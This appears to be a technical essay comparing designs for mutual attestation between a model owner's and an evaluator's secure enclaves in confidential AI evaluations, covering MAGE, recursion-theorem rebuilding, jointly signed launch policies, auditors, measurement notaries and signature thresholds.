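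Chen and Zhang tested MAGE on a ThinkPad laptop with an Intel i5-6200U processor and 8 GB of memory. Each table entry took 48 bytes, so one page could hold entries for 85 enclaves. Deriving one measurement from a one-page table took 21.7 microseconds, averaged over 10,000 runs. MAGE added 62 KB to the enclave's memory, 4 KB for the table and about 58 KB for code. Part of that code is a SHA-256 library that many enclaves already contain. Time and memory both grow with the table, and a group of 10,000 enclaves would need a table of 118 pages, or 472 KB.

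The timing test used a dummy enclave that derived its own measurement, so it timed the hash calculation but not a full exchange between two parties. For two parties, the calculation takes negligible time. A separate demonstration, described in the paper's *Artifact Appendix*, builds three enclaves that each derive the measurements of all three. The three resulting lists should match one another and the enclaves' actual measurements.

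The software changes are a bigger obstacle. Intel's standard loader doesn't load the shared section last, so every machine that runs a MAGE enclave needs a modified loader, and the developers need a modified signing tool and an extra library. Chen and Zhang also describe a version for the standard loader. Its table includes a hash of whatever loads after the table, and at run time the enclave fetches that material from untrusted storage and checks it against the hash.

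The MAGE paper says its method should extend to other hardware, including AMD's, but gives no detailed procedure. AMD's launch digest looks suitable because it is also updated page by page. The running digest could serve as the intermediate state, provided the launch software loaded the shared page last. If the owner used AMD hardware and the evaluator used Intel, each enclave would also need code that reproduces the other chip's measurement process.

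### What the proofs of MAGE cover

Two groups have analysed MAGE formally. *Cerisier* includes a computer-checked proof for a pair of enclaves modelled on it. One signs the number 42, the other signs 43, and they exchange the signed numbers through an untrusted program that may do anything. The proof shows that once each enclave has attested the other, it can rely on the number it received. The model assumes that the hash of two joined pieces is their two separate hashes joined together, which is not true of SHA-256. It also describes an experimental processor design rather than SGX. The proof therefore supports MAGE's logic more than its implementation.

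*πRA*, by Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese, compares MAGE with an idealised system in which programs can simply name the program they want to talk to. It proves that an attacker can do essentially nothing against MAGE that they couldn't do against the ideal system. The one exception, which the original MAGE paper missed, is that MAGE can't tell copies of the same enclave apart.

Lanckriet and colleagues give the example of an enclave that answers 5 the first time anyone asks and 6 every time after that. A client that asks twice should never receive 5 twice, but an attacker can make this happen by starting a second copy of the enclave, which has the same measurement, and sending the second request there. With one client and one enclave, a shared session key prevents this, because the second copy doesn't have the key. Session keys aren't enough when several enclaves depend on the same one. Suppose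 an evaluator splits its tests between two grading compartments, both of which query the owner's compartment. Each could have a secure session with a different copy, and the copies could have separate counters and logs. Lanckriet and colleagues suggest a group key exchange, among other remedies, and think MAGE was never meant to prevent such attacks.

The same weakness affects the other two designs, since a measurement identifies a program and not a particular running copy of it.

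### Rebuilding the peer from its source

MAGE has to follow the measurement process of a particular chip. Imamura avoids this by working with source code. The method uses a result from mathematical logic, Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938. It guarantees that whatever we want a program to do with its own source code, some program does it without receiving a copy from outside. For every computable f, there is a program e such that

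φ_e(x) = f(e, x)

where φ_e(x) is what program e computes when given the input x. The best-known example is a "quine", a program that prints its own source. A version of the theorem that Imamura takes from the logician Raymond Smullyan covers several programs at once. For two programs, a and b, it gives

φ_a(x) = f_A(a, b, x)

φ_b(x) = f_B(a, b, x)

Here f_A is what the owner's program should do given the source code of both programs, such as computing b's measurement and comparing it with an attestation report. These equations always have a solution, but those for hard-coded hashes may not. A hard-coded program must contain its peer's finished hash, while these programs contain instructions for computing it.

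Imamura's tool for Python, PyReflect, shows how this works. The developers write each program normally but put a label, such as "B", wherever A needs B's source. The tool replaces each label with a call to a rebuilding function. It then packs the bodies of all the programs, a fixed header and the text of the rebuilding function into one block of data, d. The finished source of any program M is

header || "I am M" || "data = d" || rebuilding function || body of M

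To rebuild B, program A unpacks d and joins the pieces in this order, with B's name and body in place of its own. For the line that contains d, the function copies A's own d, which is identical in every program of the group, so d doesn't need to contain a copy of itself. The result matches B's source byte for byte.

The next step depends on what the hardware measures. If β is the build process and μ is the measurement procedure, B's reference value is

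r_B = μ(β(b))

A Python script needs no build, so A hashes the source it has reconstructed. For an enclave image, A has to build B's image inside itself and measure the result. The build must be reproducible, or A's measurement won't match that of the running image.

This gives more than MAGE does, because each program has access to its peer's source, not just its hash. A can confirm from B's source that B will check A, and can see which code B will check it against. An auditor who has the source of one program can reconstruct all the others. A program can also rebuild itself and compare the result with its own attestation report. Imamura says this last check finds faulty builds and deployment mistakes but does not protect a node that is already compromised.

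### What the rebuild costs

Imamura measured the overhead on AWS Nitro Enclaves with NixReflect, a version of the tool for Nix, a language for describing software builds. Amazon's usual build tools generally don't produce identical images from the same source, so Imamura used a Nix-based tool from the bank Monzo instead. The two programs were deliberately simple, and each only rebuilt the other and computed its reference values. Their templates came to 0.9 KB together, and NixReflect turned them into two source files of 3.4 KB each.

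The host was an Amazon server with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. It ran one enclave at a time, and each enclave had two processors and 2 GB. For comparison, a second pair of enclaves only reconstructed and hashed the peer's source. The times below are averages over ten runs for each node.

| | Hash the peer's source | Rebuild the peer's image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivation, node 1 | 0.069 s | 6.853 s |
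| Derivation, node 2 | 0.064 s | 6.839 s |
| Launch to result, node 1 | 1.554 s | 8.415 s |
| Launch to result, node 2 | 1.429 s | 8.524 s |
| Image size | about 42 MB | about 50 MB |

Rebuilding took about 100 times as long as hashing. But an owner and an evaluator couldn't use hashing instead, because Nitro measures the image, and a hash of the source wouldn't match anything in the attestation report. The hashing test only shows how much of the time is due to the build. Imamura ran the enclaves in debug mode and timed them from console messages, which is accurate enough for a seven-second build but too coarse to measure times below a tenth of a second exactly.

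These times are weak evidence of how long a real model server would take to rebuild. Such a server needs an inference engine, numerical libraries and GPU drivers, and the evaluator's compartment would have to contain the inputs and tools to rebuild all the measured parts. Imamura expects the time, the image size and probably the memory to grow with the amount of software, but tested nothing larger. The burden would also be uneven, because the owner's compartment would rebuild a fairly small grader while the evaluator's would rebuild the whole model server.

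A slow build may be acceptable if it happens only once. I worry more about adding the build tools to the trusted computing base. They run inside an enclave that holds secret prompts, so both parties have to trust them. Attestable builds could remove the tools from the evaluator's compartment by having a separate enclave build the code beforehand and sign the result.

The weights can't be part of the rebuilt image, because the evaluator's compartment would then need a copy of them. But the owner could write a hash of the weights into its source code and have the program load only weights that match it. The measurement of the owner's compartment would then also fix the weights, so the evaluator would know that they couldn't change between two runs of the same program. The evaluator still couldn't tell from the hash whether the weights belonged to the model that customers use.

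### One image with two roles

Two parties can avoid the problem by running the same program. Each compartment requests an attestation report about itself, reads its own measurement, and accepts only peers whose measurement matches, so nobody has to write a reference value into the code. Imamura traces the design to Beekman, Manferdelli and Wagner (2016). Chen and Zhang point to an earlier protocol by Greveler, Justus and Löhr (2012) for copying a system between two machines with identical software.

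An evaluation needs the two sides to behave differently, so the shared program contains both parties' code and a setting chooses between them at launch. That setting is outside the measured code, so a matching measurement doesn't show which role a peer is playing. The program therefore has to include its role in the attestation report. The other side also has to confirm, by reading the code, that the program can't change its role after starting, behaves according to that role, and reports it truthfully. Otherwise a peer could claim to be the grader while running in a different role.

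This is the simplest of the three designs to build, since it works with ordinary attestation and needs neither a shared table nor a build inside an enclave. It would suit an evaluation that runs on a jointly written, open-source program, where the weights and prompts are the only secrets and each party loads its own after attestation. The drawback is that the evaluator's compartment would be larger, because it would have to include the inference engine and its libraries even though it never runs a model, and that code would still need review.

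Imamura's method keeps the two programs separate, so the evaluator's compartment doesn't have to run any of the owner's code. But a compartment that rebuilds its peer's image may still contain the peer's libraries and build tools, which limits the benefit of separating them. The compartment can discard the rebuilt image and the temporary files once it has the reference value.

### What each side has to show

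| | MAGE | Recursion theorem | Common image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What every enclave contains | A table of hash states | The source of every program | The code for every role |
| Where the peer's measurement comes from | Finishing the peer's hash | Hashing or rebuilding the peer's source | The enclave's own attestation report |
| What a party must hand over | A hash state and a few numbers | Its full source | Its code, at least in compiled form |
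| Special requirements | Modified signing tool, extra library, usually a modified loader | A build that gives identical results every time | A role setting that the code handles correctly |

In Imamura's method, the model owner's and evaluator's enclaves each contain the other party's source code. Enclave memory protection doesn't keep that code secret, because the parties build the images before launch and anyone with the source of one program can reconstruct the other. The method is therefore unsuitable if the inference code or the grading code is a trade secret. Test prompts can stay secret if the evaluator loads them later as data.

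With MAGE, a party can keep its code private and contribute only the hash state. The state doesn't reveal the code, although someone who already had a copy could check it against the state. But the evaluator then knows which measurement to expect without knowing what the program does. If the owner's program secretly saved every prompt, the evaluator's compartment would still derive the correct measurement and accept it. Chen and Zhang designed MAGE for a different workflow, in which the developers share their enclaves with each other, inspect them, and compute the table entries themselves.

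The code can supply the accepted measurements, but people still have to decide beforehand that the code is acceptable. A program that holds its peer's source can hash it or compare it with another copy, but it has no general way to tell whether the source is safe. These designs prevent anyone from quietly revising the decision after launch. This also makes patching awkward, because changing one program normally means rebuilding the whole group.

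If both parties are willing to show each other their code, I think the common image is the better starting point, and Imamura's method becomes worthwhile when the two programs are too different to combine. If one party won't show its code, only MAGE still works, and the other party needs another reason to believe the hidden program won't keep its data, such as an auditor's approval or a sandbox that stops the program from sending anything out.

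## The case for a policy that both parties sign before launch

People have to decide which programs are acceptable anyway, so they can write the decision down instead of building it into the code. The model owner and the evaluator list the measurements and settings they accept, both sign the list, and each compartment receives it as data at launch. They can then change the list by relaunching the compartments, without rebuilding the programs.

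This also removes the circular dependency between the two measurements. Let P be the launch policy and d its digest. Then

m_A = H(C_A)

m_B = H(C_B)

d = H(P), where P contains m_A and m_B

The digest depends on the measurements but not the other way around, so the parties can finish both programs before writing the policy. But the host delivers the policy, and a different policy would leave the code measurements unchanged. Each compartment therefore needs a trustworthy way to show its peer which policy it received.

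### Identical lists in the Decent platform

*Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way* (Zheng and Arden, 2020) describes a platform for Intel SGX that handles this with matching lists. Its example is a ride-sharing service whose components run on machines owned by people who don't trust each other. Each component loads an "AuthList" when it starts and cannot change it afterward. Each entry pairs a program's hash with the service it may provide. The example list has one program for billing, one for payments and two for matching riders with drivers, because a service may need several builds for different platforms or older versions. A simple AI evaluation would need two entries, one for the model server and one for the grader.

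A connection between two components works like this:

1. Each machine runs a small enclave called a Decent Server, which creates a key pair and obtains an attestation report that covers its public key.
2. A component loads its list, creates its own key pair, and identifies itself to the server on the same machine through local attestation.
3. The server signs a certificate containing the component's public key, the hash of its code and its list.
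4. When two components connect, they exchange certificates. Each accepts the other only if the signatures are valid, the peer's code is on the list for the expected service, and the two lists are identical.

Approving a peer would not be enough without identical lists. Suppose the owner's model server passes every prompt to a separate safety filter. The evaluator's compartment has approved the server, but if the server could load its own list, the host could add a malicious filter to that list, and the server would send the prompts to that filter. When the lists must match, the evaluator's compartment has already approved every program that the model server may contact.

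Matching lists don't prove that anyone agreed to them. If one host launches both compartments with the same bad list, they will accept each other. Zheng and Arden rely on the client to prevent this by keeping its own copy of the list and refusing to connect to components that carry a different one. In an evaluation, the owner and the evaluator would each make the same check before uploading weights or prompts.

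They checked the protocol with ProVerif, an automated protocol analyzer, and found that it protects the secrecy and authenticity of the application's data. The result doesn't cover flaws in the listed programs. When sessions were short, their test application ran up to 7.5 times faster by reusing certificates than by repeating remote attestation. This speedup would hardly matter to an evaluation that attests once and then runs for hours.

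*SRAS* (Tian, She and Li, 2024) comes closer to a contract between organisations. Every party runs the same open-source checking enclave on its own premises. The parties negotiate one policy, which all of them must approve, covering the accepted platform versions, the out-of-date platforms they will tolerate and the identities of all the enclaves. The checking enclaves put the policy's hash into their attestation reports. Once a checking enclave has confirmed that the others hold the same policy, it accepts their results for the enclaves they have checked locally. The prototype completed the whole authentication in under a second. Tian and colleagues emphasise that, unlike MAGE, SRAS lets one party update its enclave without changes to the other programs.

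### Launch fields outside the code measurement

Decent puts the list in a certificate, and Tian and colleagues put the policy's hash in a field that the enclave's software fills. Both methods rely on the enclave's software to report the policy truthfully. Some chips offer another place, a field that the host fills once at launch. The chip includes the field in every attestation report, and nobody can change it while the enclave runs. Its contents don't affect the code measurement.

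| Technology | Launch field | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel SGX, on newer processors | CONFIG_ID | 64 bytes |
| Intel TDX | MR_CONFIG_ID | 48 bytes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | HOST_DATA | 32 bytes |

The field is too small for a whole policy, but it can hold the policy's digest. Imamura describes how a compartment can receive the full policy separately and use it only after checking that its digest matches the one in the field.

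The design document for configuration data in Open Enclave, a toolkit for writing enclave programs, explains why the launch field must not change after launch. An SGX enclave might contain a JavaScript interpreter that runs scripts supplied by the host. The enclave could put the script's hash into the field that its software fills, but a malicious script may be able to request a report and put an innocent script's hash there, because SGX has no barrier between programs inside one enclave. If the host has to commit to a hash at launch, the enclave's original code can check the script against it before running the script. A malicious script then can't misreport its identity, because it can't alter the launch field.

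The Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists two more fields of this kind on TDX. MROWNER is for the identity of the virtual machine's owner, and MROWNERCONFIG is for settings specific to the workload. A launch policy might therefore fit better in MROWNERCONFIG than in MR_CONFIG_ID, which is meant for information such as the operating system's configuration. The parties need to agree on which field to use.

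The host fills these fields and can put anything in them. *i386/tdx*, a patch to the virtual machine software QEMU, lets whoever launches a TDX machine supply all three values, and sets them to zeros by default. Letting the host set the values is safe as long as somebody checks the value in the signed report. A compartment should treat a field of zeros as a failed check, because the host may have left the policy out. The chip may also not support the feature, and Open Enclave specifies zeros in that case too.

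Momose, Qin and colleagues (2025) used SGX's CONFIG_ID field to solve the problem of mutual reference, in a design that Imamura summarises. One program has the other's measurement written into its code. The second program can't contain the first one's measurement, so the host puts it into the second program's CONFIG_ID at launch. The second program reads the field and accepts only a peer with that measurement. The first program checks the same field in the second program's report and refuses to connect if the measurement there isn't its own. The team could have supplied the value while the program was running, but preferred to bind it to the report so that the service couldn't change it later, as atsuki-momose explained in *Support for Key Separation and Sharing (KSS)*, a discussion with the developers of the enclave software Gramine.

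With a digest in the field, the parties can also control what happens after launch. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) does this for containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. It is the basis of confidential containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's operating system and a "guest agent", a program that starts containers at the host's request. Without further limits, the host could start the approved containers, wait for the secrets to arrive, and then load another container that lets an attacker in. The earlier attestation report would still be valid.

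The customer therefore writes a policy that identifies the contents of each permitted container by hash. It also covers actions such as starting a process, attaching storage, writing logs and dumping a program's stack. The host puts the policy's digest into HOST_DATA and passes the policy to the virtual machine, which hashes it again and compares the result with HOST_DATA. From then on, the guest agent checks the policy before each action. A remote verifier checks both the launch measurement and HOST_DATA. Policy checks added about 1% overhead to running in an enclave, including in a test with an AI inference server.

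The model owner and the evaluator could write the policy for this arrangement together. Both compartments would start from the same open-source base, and each party would supply its own program as a container whose hash is in the policy. Both parties could then inspect the code that enforces the policy, even if one of them kept its own program secret.

### What the policy contains

The table sets out a model launch policy for an evaluation with two compartments. The last column shows why both parties need to sign every part of it.

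| Field | Who drafts it | Who can check it | What could go wrong if only one party signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement for each role: one for the model server, one for the grader | Each party, for its own program | The other party, if it can rebuild the program from source | The signer swaps in a program that saves whatever it receives |
| Minimum firmware versions for the processor and GPU | Either party, from the chip makers' security notices | Both | The signer allows firmware with a known flaw |
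| Debug mode: off | Either party | Both, in the attestation report | The signer turns debugging on, and the host can read the enclave's memory |
| Permitted settings: a hash of the weights, a limit on the number of prompts, no logging, no remote login | The owner for the model, the evaluator for the tests | Both can read them, but only the owner knows which model the hash belongs to | The owner turns on logging, or the evaluator raises the limit |
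| Output recipients: total score to both parties, nothing else | The evaluator, usually | Both | The evaluator gets the model's full answers, or the owner gets the prompts |
| Expiry date | Either party | Both | The signer extends an agreement that the other party thinks has ended |
| Version number | Whoever edits the draft | Both | The signer gives two different policies the same number |
| Required signatures: owner and evaluator | Both | Both | The signer removes the other party |
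| Amendment rule: both must sign a new version, and nothing changes during a run | Both | Both | The signer changes any other field later |

The measurements are the hardest fields to check. The evaluator can look up a firmware version in a few minutes, but to check the owner's measurement it has to obtain the source code, read it, build it and compare the hashes. Otherwise it relies on the owner's word about what the program does. The owner has the same problem with the grader, though the grader is probably much smaller.

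The policy's output field should contain each recipient's public key, so that the compartment can encrypt the result to that key. A name isn't enough, because the host controls the network and could send a message addressed to "the evaluator" anywhere. The policy should also specify the exact form of the output.

Without a trusted clock, an enclave can't enforce an expiry date by itself. The parties can enforce it by refusing to upload anything after that date, but the date doesn't let them retrieve weights or prompts already inside a running compartment. The compartment's own program has to delete those.

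The policy shouldn't contain secrets, because it normally passes through the host in readable form. Hashes and version numbers are usually harmless. If the number of test prompts is sensitive, the evaluator could agree to an upper limit instead of the exact number.

What the parties permit by signing a policy also depends on how it identifies programs. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for attestation with downloadable verification software, lets a verifier authorise either one exact component or a component signer. Authorising a signer avoids a policy change for each new version, and it is reasonable when the signer is a chip maker that both parties already trust. Between an owner and an evaluator, it has the same weakness as relying on SGX developer keys, so the policy should specify an exact measurement for each role.

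The launch field presents the same choice. Open Enclave suggests that the field could hold the hash of a signing key instead of a document, with a separate 16-bit field for the document's version number. If only the owner held the key, the owner could write any policy it liked. The parties could use this method safely if the field held a hash of both their public keys and the compartment required both signatures, but then the field alone would no longer identify one exact policy.

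### How a compartment checks the policy

Suppose the owner signs P to produce s_O, and the evaluator signs it to produce s_E. The host launches each compartment with d in its launch field and supplies P and the two signatures. Before accepting any secrets, the compartment's measured code does the following:

1. It hashes P and confirms that the result equals the value in its own launch field, which it reads from its own attestation report.
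2. It verifies s_O with the owner's public key and s_E with the evaluator's.
3. It obtains the peer's attestation report and checks the signatures and session keys, as in any mutual attestation.
4. It confirms that the peer's launch field also holds d.
5. It looks up the peer's role in P and compares the measurement there with the one in the peer's report. It then checks the firmware versions and debug setting.

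The public keys for step 2 must not come from P. If they did, a forger could write a new policy, list two of its own keys as the required signers, and sign with both. The measured code should contain the public keys instead. Including them doesn't create a loop, but replacing a lost key changes the measurements of both programs. On TDX, the parties could instead put a hash of the two keys in MROWNER and check that field as well.

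The measurement must cover the code that runs steps 1 and 2. If a launch script on the host verified the signatures, the host could edit the script to approve everything. A checking program that the enclave downloaded after launch would be no safer unless measured code first checked it against a known hash. In either case, the attestation report could still match what the parties expected.

The chip does not enforce the policy either. It copies 32, 48 or 64 bytes into a report without interpreting them. A program that never reads its launch field can still produce a report with d in it. The digest is therefore useful to a peer only alongside the measurement of a program that is known to check the policy and obey it. Johnson and colleagues require a remote verifier to check both the digest and the measurement for this reason.

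### When the host substitutes a policy

Suppose the agreed policy, P, allows only the total score to leave the owner's compartment. The host writes an altered policy, P', with digest d', which also sends a copy of every prompt to a storage account the host controls. The host launches the evaluator's compartment with P and its digest, d, but launches the owner's compartment with P' and d'.

The owner's compartment runs the approved program, so its measurement is still m_A, and a check of the code alone would pass. But its attestation report has d' in the launch field. The evaluator's compartment compares this with d, finds that they differ, and closes the connection before sending any prompts. The host can't replace d' with d in the finished report without invalidating the chip's signature.

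The evaluator's compartment must use its own copy of d for this comparison. If it read d' from the report and then looked up a policy with that digest, it would find P' and everything would appear consistent. *TrustMee* similarly requires that its verification software not influence the choice of the policy or reference values used to appraise that software.

The host has other options:

| What the host tries | What prevents it |
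| --- | --- |
| It puts d in the owner's compartment's launch field but supplies P' | The compartment hashes P', gets d', and stops |
| It launches both compartments with P' and d' | The launch fields match each other, but P' lacks valid signatures from both parties |
| It also changes both programs so that they skip the signature check | The measurements change, and the evaluator notices before uploading its prompts |
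| It launches both compartments with an old policy that both parties really signed | The evaluator compares the launch field with the digest of the current policy before uploading its prompts |

In the last two cases, the compartments can't detect the problem by checking each other, so the evaluator has to check its own compartment's report first, and the owner must do the same before loading its weights. A party that compares both the measurement and the digest every time would also detect the second attack without any signature check in the enclave. The signature check is therefore a backup for a single evaluation with people watching. It matters more if an automatic service releases the prompts or weights after checking only the measurement.

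The result is the same if the owner is the host and substitutes the policy itself. The owner can launch its own compartment with P', but the evaluator's compartment will refuse to connect. The owner can stop the evaluation, as any host can, but it can't get the prompts by changing the policy.

### Whether the signers can judge what they sign

Imamura's objection that an enclave can't evaluate a measurement supplied from outside applies here too. Matching lists show only that the enclaves received the same hashes, and moving a hash into a launch field doesn't change this.

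The people signing the policy can judge the hash, so the enclave doesn't have to. Before signing, the evaluator's engineers can read the owner's source code, build it themselves, and confirm that the build's measurement matches the one in the policy. The owner's engineers can do the same with the grader. The compartments then only have to confirm that they received the document those people signed.

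Imamura's scheme also requires people to do this review. But it keeps the source and the measurement together, whereas a policy with only a hash depends on somebody keeping the right version of the source. The parties can reduce this risk by adding a hash of the source code and the exact build instructions to the policy.

Trask and colleagues' 2024 pilot provides some evidence that two organisations can review and sign a computation together. The researcher submitted evaluation code with policies for its inputs, outputs and running conditions, and both sides examined and signed all the code that would run. Trask and colleagues report that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the evaluation and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. But the model was GPT-2, the dataset had five rows, and the researcher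 could see the model's architecture. Reviewing a production model server would take far longer.

The reply fails if the signer isn't allowed to read the program, because signing a hash commits the owner to a program without showing the evaluator what it does. It also fails if the build isn't reproducible, since the evaluator could read the source code but couldn't show that the measurement came from it. Reading the program is also not enough if its behaviour depends on settings that it loads after measurement and that the policy doesn't fix.

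Even with full access, signers may also not understand what they are approving. Participants in the 2024 pilot found that the process exposed a lot of technical detail, and asked for something closer to the lock icon that browsers show for a secure connection. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, describes the same difficulty. It draws on interviews and workshops with AI labs, auditors and others between 2021 and 2023. The designer prototyped a voting screen on which either party could veto a computation, and a simplified view for people without technical training. Most of the difficulty came from interpreting low-level security guarantees, being unsure how the software would enforce policies, and reaching agreement.

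A lock icon would make signing easier, but the signer would then rely on whoever wrote the software that displays it. Plain descriptions next to the exact values may be enough for the output and settings fields, because a manager can understand "only the total score leaves the enclave". But a description cannot replace a review of the program behind a measurement, so each party needs at least one signer who has reviewed that program or can name the person who did.

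## The case for an outside authority that approves measurements

The model owner and the evaluator could choose a body they both trust, let it examine the code, and accept whatever measurements it approves. This is useful mainly because they may be unable to review the code themselves. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), by a Microsoft team including Delignat-Lavaud and Fournet, argues that users of a cloud service can't realistically review and rebuild all its code, because reviewers miss critical flaws for years and many services change weekly. The team therefore expects a few organisations to do the audits for everyone. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly suggests that all cloud customers could rely on one vetted audit of a vendor, which would spread the cost.

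### Teaclave's auditors

Apache Teaclave is an open-source platform whose services run in separate SGX enclaves and attest to each other. Its *Mutual Attestation* document assumes that users don't trust whoever built the software, so a developer's signing key is not enough. Each enclave must check its peer's exact measurement, which brings back the circular dependency. Teaclave solves this by assuming that all the participants trust several auditors.

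Let K be the auditors' public keys and L the list of approved measurements. In a two-party evaluation,

m_A = H(C_A || K)

m_B = H(C_B || K)

L = (model server: m_A, grader: m_B)

The keys exist before either program is finished, and neither program contains L, so there is no loop. The procedure is:

1. The developers build the auditors' public keys into every enclave.
2. The auditors examine the source code and binaries. If they are satisfied, they sign L and publish it.
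3. The host gives each enclave L and the signatures at launch. The enclave checks the signatures with its built-in keys before it serves any requests.
4. When two enclaves connect, each takes the attestation report from the other's TLS certificate, looks up the other's role in L, and compares the measurements.

The auditors' keys have to be part of the measured code, like the signers' keys in a jointly signed policy. Apache Teaclave's *Configurations in Teaclave* treats the list of approved measurements as untrusted input, which is acceptable because a forger can't produce the auditors' signatures.

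With an outside authority, a new version of a program is easier to approve than in MAGE or Imamura's scheme, since the auditors only have to sign a new list. Replacing an auditor still changes every enclave's measurement.

Apache Teaclave's function for checking the signed list requires every signature to match a built-in key, but it sets no minimum number of signatures. An empty set would pass unless the code that calls the function rejects it. Two copies of one auditor's signature would also pass, so a deployment that wants two auditors to agree has to count different keys. The list contains only names and measurements, with no date or version number, so a host could supply an old list that the auditors really signed.

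Teaclave's description of the design includes no real auditor. The repository comes with three fake auditors for testing, along with their private keys, so anyone could use them to approve any program, and a production system would have to replace them. The Apache Incubator's *Apache Teaclave (Incubating)* page lists the platform's last release as May 2023. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Teaclave* (2026) board reports, the project's releases since it left the incubator in August 2025 have been developer kits. Teaclave therefore shows how enclaves could use auditors' approvals, but not whether rivals would agree on the auditors.

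### The measurement notary

Teaclave's list is a file. In October 2025 an architect at Amazon's cloud business and another at Fireblocks, a company that protects digital assets, described a service that does the same job. Their example in AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* is a pair of enclaves that jointly sign messages and must attest to each other first. If a program's developer knows the accepted measurements in advance and they rarely change, the developer can write them into the code. Otherwise, a "measurement notary" keeps the current list:

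1. An engineer builds the notary's own enclave image once, on a machine with no network connection and strict access control.
2. A person or an automated build system submits a new measurement.
3. The notary accepts the measurement if K of N authorised signers have approved it. It records who submitted what.
4. When enclave A sends its attestation report to enclave B, B asks the notary for the accepted measurements and compares them with the report.

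The notary can also take measurements directly from an enclave that builds other enclaves. In Fireblocks' design, several maintainers must sign the exact version of the source code before the build starts. The notary can then trace the measurement to its source code, but still relies on the maintainers' judgement of that code.

B must also recognise the genuine notary. The simplest way is to build the notary's measurement into B. If the notary's code changes often, AWS suggests checking only the field that identifies the key used to sign its image. As with SGX developer keys, whoever holds the key could then substitute another program for the notary. A company running both enclaves might accept this, but a model owner and an evaluator would first have to agree on who holds the key.

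B fetches the list when needed, so the accepted measurements can change without a relaunch. This makes updates easier but creates a risk for a party whose secrets are already inside, because a new approval could take effect between two connections. The notary's records would show who had approved the program, but by then B would already have sent it the data.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose the model owner, the evaluator and one neutral body can each sign a measurement. If approval requires k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals block it, because only k − 1 signers remain.

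| Rule | Signatures to approve | Refusals to block | Can the owner and the neutral signer override the evaluator? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-of-2, the parties alone | 2 | 1 | There is no neutral signer, and each party has a veto |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | No, and any one signer can block |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of signers, making a bad program harder to approve makes a good one easier to block.

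Under 2-of-3, any two of the owner, the evaluator and the neutral signer can approve a measurement, even if the owner or the evaluator objects. This protects the evaluator less than 2-of-2 with no neutral signer, because a dishonest owner no longer needs the evaluator's signature. It can instead deceive or pressure the neutral signer, or steal its key. In return, neither party can stop the project by refusing a routine update or losing a key.

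Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, software for services that several organisations govern together, shows how such an override works. In the example in Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, three members vote on whether to add a fourth. Members 1 and 3 vote yes, member 2 votes no, and the proposal passes. The framework then carries it out and records the signed votes in a ledger. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* documentation lists similar proposals for adding and removing trusted measurements. If member 2 were an evaluator and the proposal were to approve the owner's new model server, the server would be approved despite the evaluator's vote against it.

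Members 1 and 3 also changed who can vote next time. If a majority can admit new signers, the owner and the neutral body could add an ally and outvote the evaluator more easily. The rule for changing the signers should therefore be at least as strict as the rule for approving measurements. In Microsoft's framework, a "constitution" sets the voting rule, so the members could require unanimity.

An evaluator that loses a vote can still refuse to upload its prompts if it learns of the vote in time. Being outvoted is dangerous when a compartment already holds the prompts and reads the accepted measurements from a notary, or when an automatic service releases the prompts to any approved program.

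With three equal signers, only a 3-of-3 rule restores both parties' vetoes, but it also gives one to the neutral body, which may have no stake in whether the evaluation happens. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes this rule for robots, where a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator might all have to approve new software. An attacker would then have to compromise all three. The parties could instead keep 2-of-2 and have the neutral body publish a review that they read before signing.

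Whoever installs the approved program need not be one of the signers. Lit Protocol, which runs a key service in enclaves, requires a group of signers to approve a new program's hash, and deploying the program is a separate step. The key service releases keys only to programs with an approved hash, so an unapproved program gets no keys even if someone deploys it.

### Approving a measurement and verifying a report

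Approving a measurement means deciding that a program is acceptable, while verifying a report means checking that a particular enclave is running that program on genuine hardware. RFC 9334 separates the two jobs, and a party may want to delegate one without the other.

A dishonest approver can put a harmful program on the list, but others can see the entry and investigate it. A dishonest verifier can pass a machine that has no enclave, and an evaluator that receives only the verifier's answer has no way to check it.

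Both AI pilots used vendors' services for verification. In the 2024 pilot, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation reports, and Microsoft also supplied the cloud machine. Trask and colleagues wrote that anyone could run such a service, so the parties didn't have to trust these two companies in particular, but that they did have to trust whoever ran it. The 2026 pilot relied on Google's own services, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge required extra trust in Google.

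The 2026 evaluators also depended on Google for some of the reference values, which it publishes for the operating system inside the enclave. The source is open and outsiders have validated the build pipeline, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build because the process takes Google's private signing keys as inputs.

In 2025, the security company CENSUS tested Google Cloud machines with Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services. It found that the core checks worked as expected, but that the way the hardware signs reports created a similar concentration of trust in the vendors.

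A single service can end up both approving measurements and judging reports. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) uses the term "verifier policies" for both the accepted measurements and the rules for judging a report. It warns that such policies may keep accepting old versions with known vulnerabilities. If the owner ran the verifier, it could leave a leaky version of its model server on the accepted list, and the evaluator would see only that the check had passed.

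AWS describes an arrangement in which each enclave proves its identity to Amazon's key management service, which then lets it decrypt a shared secret. An enclave that has the secret can show the other that it passed, so the two don't examine each other's reports. This is easy to build, but both parties have to rely on Amazon's service and on whoever sets its rules.

Trask and colleagues recommend a design in which every participant verifies the report for itself, without a central service. A participant can still ask an auditor, the other party or an independent rebuilder to compute the expected measurement from the source code. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce enclave builds, likewise notes that a few skilled users can compute the measurement and publish it for everyone else.

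Delegating a rebuild is safer than delegating a vote. With a reproducible build, all honest rebuilders get the same measurement, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Under 2-of-3 approval, the other two signers can outvote an honest objector. However, a successful rebuild doesn't show that the source is safe.

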